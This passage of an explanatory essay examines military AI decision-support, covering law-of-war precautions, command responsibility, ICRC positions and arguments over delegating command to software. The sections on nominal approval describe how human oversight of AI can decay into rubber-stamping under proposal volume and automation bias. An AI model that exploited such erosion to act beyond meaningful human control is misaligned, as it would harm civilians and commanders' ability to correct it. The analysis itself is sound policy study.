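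Trump's memorandum tells the Pentagon to adopt AI systems that "respect the chain of command and operational authorities", according to AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026). That requirement would be hard to reconcile with a machine that issued its own orders to a brigade, but not with software that proposed everything and left an officer to press a button.

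Other American policy has moved towards fewer limits. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that in January 2026 the Pentagon decided that AI vendors must accept "any lawful use" of their models, and that the order implied the Pentagon would reassess its own earlier restraints. As the title indicates, a Senate committee has approved its own rules, but they are not binding unless Congress passes them.

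### Precautions and responsibility

The law of war applies to advice even where the directive doesn't. Under Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. They must also choose methods that keep civilian harm low, and call off the attack if the target turns out to be civilian. The United States hasn't ratified the protocol, but it accepts a duty to take feasible precautions.

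Much depends on what counts as "feasible". A five-minute check isn't feasible if an anti-ship missile will arrive in 40 seconds. It is feasible before an attack on a warehouse that will still be there tomorrow, even if the software's developer has set a one-minute countdown. An officer who let that countdown finish without a check would have a weak defence, and arguably so would the people who approved the countdown, since they helped to plan how attacks would happen.

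More options can also add to the officer's duties. When several targets offer a similar military advantage, the protocol requires attackers to choose the one where an attack is likely to cause the least danger to civilians. If an officer knows of one bridge and software shows two more that would serve equally well, the officer has to compare the danger to civilians from attacking each.

Under the rule of command responsibility, commanders can be guilty of crimes their subordinates commit if the commanders knew or should have known about the crimes and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. The rule works well enough when an AI only advises, because the officer who approves an unlawful attack is a subordinate whom a court can try. It works poorly when an AI commands, because software can't form a criminal intent, so there may be no subordinate's crime for which the general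 in charge could be responsible. Prosecutors would have to show that the general committed a crime by using the system, for instance while knowing that it often attacked civilians. In either case, the state remains responsible for what its forces do and can be required to pay compensation, but it can't be imprisoned.

The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the law of war, treats autonomous weapons and decision-support systems differently. Since 2021 it has called for new treaty rules banning autonomous weapons whose effects nobody can adequately predict and those designed to attack people. It hasn't asked for a ban on decision support, and accepts that better information could help soldiers spare civilians. But it says the software must support human judgement and not replace it, which requires users who understand its limits and have enough time to question it. These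 requirements match the tests on choice and time, though the Red Cross doesn't specify how much time is enough.

### The case for trusting human choice

People who think a human choice is a sufficient safeguard can point out that commanders have always relied on work they couldn't repeat. A general who approves a plan has not measured the ford or counted the fuel. The staff system works because the general can ask questions, can refuse the plan, and knows who will take the blame. On this view, software changes who drafts the plan but doesn't change those conditions.

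Real staffs are tired, leave things out and get attached to their first idea, but critics also tend to compare the software with an ideal staff. An officer who gets six plans from the software after seeing two from the staff has more to choose from. The officer can also consider things that nobody entered into the system, such as a battalion commander's exhaustion or a promise to an ally. In the case of the Chinese ship, somebody looked again before anyone boarded.

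This argument is convincing where waiting is the default and a refusal does little harm. It also depends on the officer being able to find out what is wrong, which is harder when a language model drafted the plan and there is no captain to question.

### When approval becomes nominal

The opposing view could be right even if officers are diligent and sceptical. Suppose a brigade has twelve units and software proposes revised orders for each one every ten minutes, or 72 proposals an hour. An officer who needs a minute to read each proposal can read 60 an hour, even working without a break. If proposals take effect unless the officer vetoes them within a minute, at least 12 an hour will go ahead unread.

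Requiring approval instead would leave 12 units an hour waiting for orders. Their commanders would complain, and the officer would learn to approve faster. Human control can weaken in this way without anyone deciding that it should. The evidence on automation bias suggests that a record of good proposals would speed this up, because people check a machine less when it is usually right.

The officer also has an incentive to approve the software's plan. If the officer rejects a good plan and soldiers die in the delay, the record shows that a person overruled the software. An officer who approves a bad plan can say that the software recommended it and that others would have done the same, but the officer's name is still on the order. In the worst case, the officer's main function is to take the blame for errors that nobody could have found in the time allowed.

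Approvals can still be meaningful when there are many proposals. An armed force can group small changes, such as a new route for a fuel truck, so that officers can focus on the few that could kill civilians or lose a battalion. It can also limit the number of proposals to what its officers can check. That gives up some of the speed it bought the software for, and it will be most tempted to raise the limit when a war is going badly.

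### The case for delegating

The third view is that armed forces should hand some command to machines because an enemy will do it anyway. Navies already let software fire at incoming missiles, for good reason. A missile that flies at 300 metres a second and appears 25 kilometres away leaves

$$\frac{25{,}000}{300}\approx83\text{ seconds}$$

and a minute of human approval would use up most of that. The American directive exempts some defensive systems of this kind from its senior review, provided that people supervise them. Attacks by hundreds of cheap drones could create the same problem for a brigade headquarters. A side that insists on choosing every response might lose people whom a faster side would have saved, and it is hard to call that the more humane policy.

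Some American planning may follow this reasoning. Life.ru's *The Pentagon will entrust AI with choosing targets for strikes in future wars* (2026) describes a US military document which warns that the speed of future war and the progress of adversaries may require fully autonomous systems. Life.ru is a Russian news site with its own reasons to report this, and it also quotes a Pentagon official who says that present technology does not select and attack targets by itself. AP provides better evidence of how a senior officer thinks. Admiral Frank Bradley, who leads US Special Operations Command, can see a future in which AI determines what to hit, but he said that people must first be confident that it will "deliver violence only where we intend it to be delivered".

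The argument is strongest when deciding takes up most of the available time, and much weaker when movement does. If the brigade spends 15 minutes deciding and four hours crossing, an instant decision would shorten the operation by about 6%. An enemy whose software decided in a second would save little time, and the saving would not help if the bridge it chose was mined. If both sides let software decide, the two systems would also react to each other before anyone could ask whether the first shot was a mistake.

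The enemy's choice is therefore a reason to delegate particular tasks, rather than command in general. A commander could let software direct the anti-drone guns at the ford for the next six hours, with a limit on where they may fire. The software could also reroute fuel trucks behind the lines, where a driver can turn round if the order was wrong. The leading battalion could not do the same once its tanks were on the bridge.
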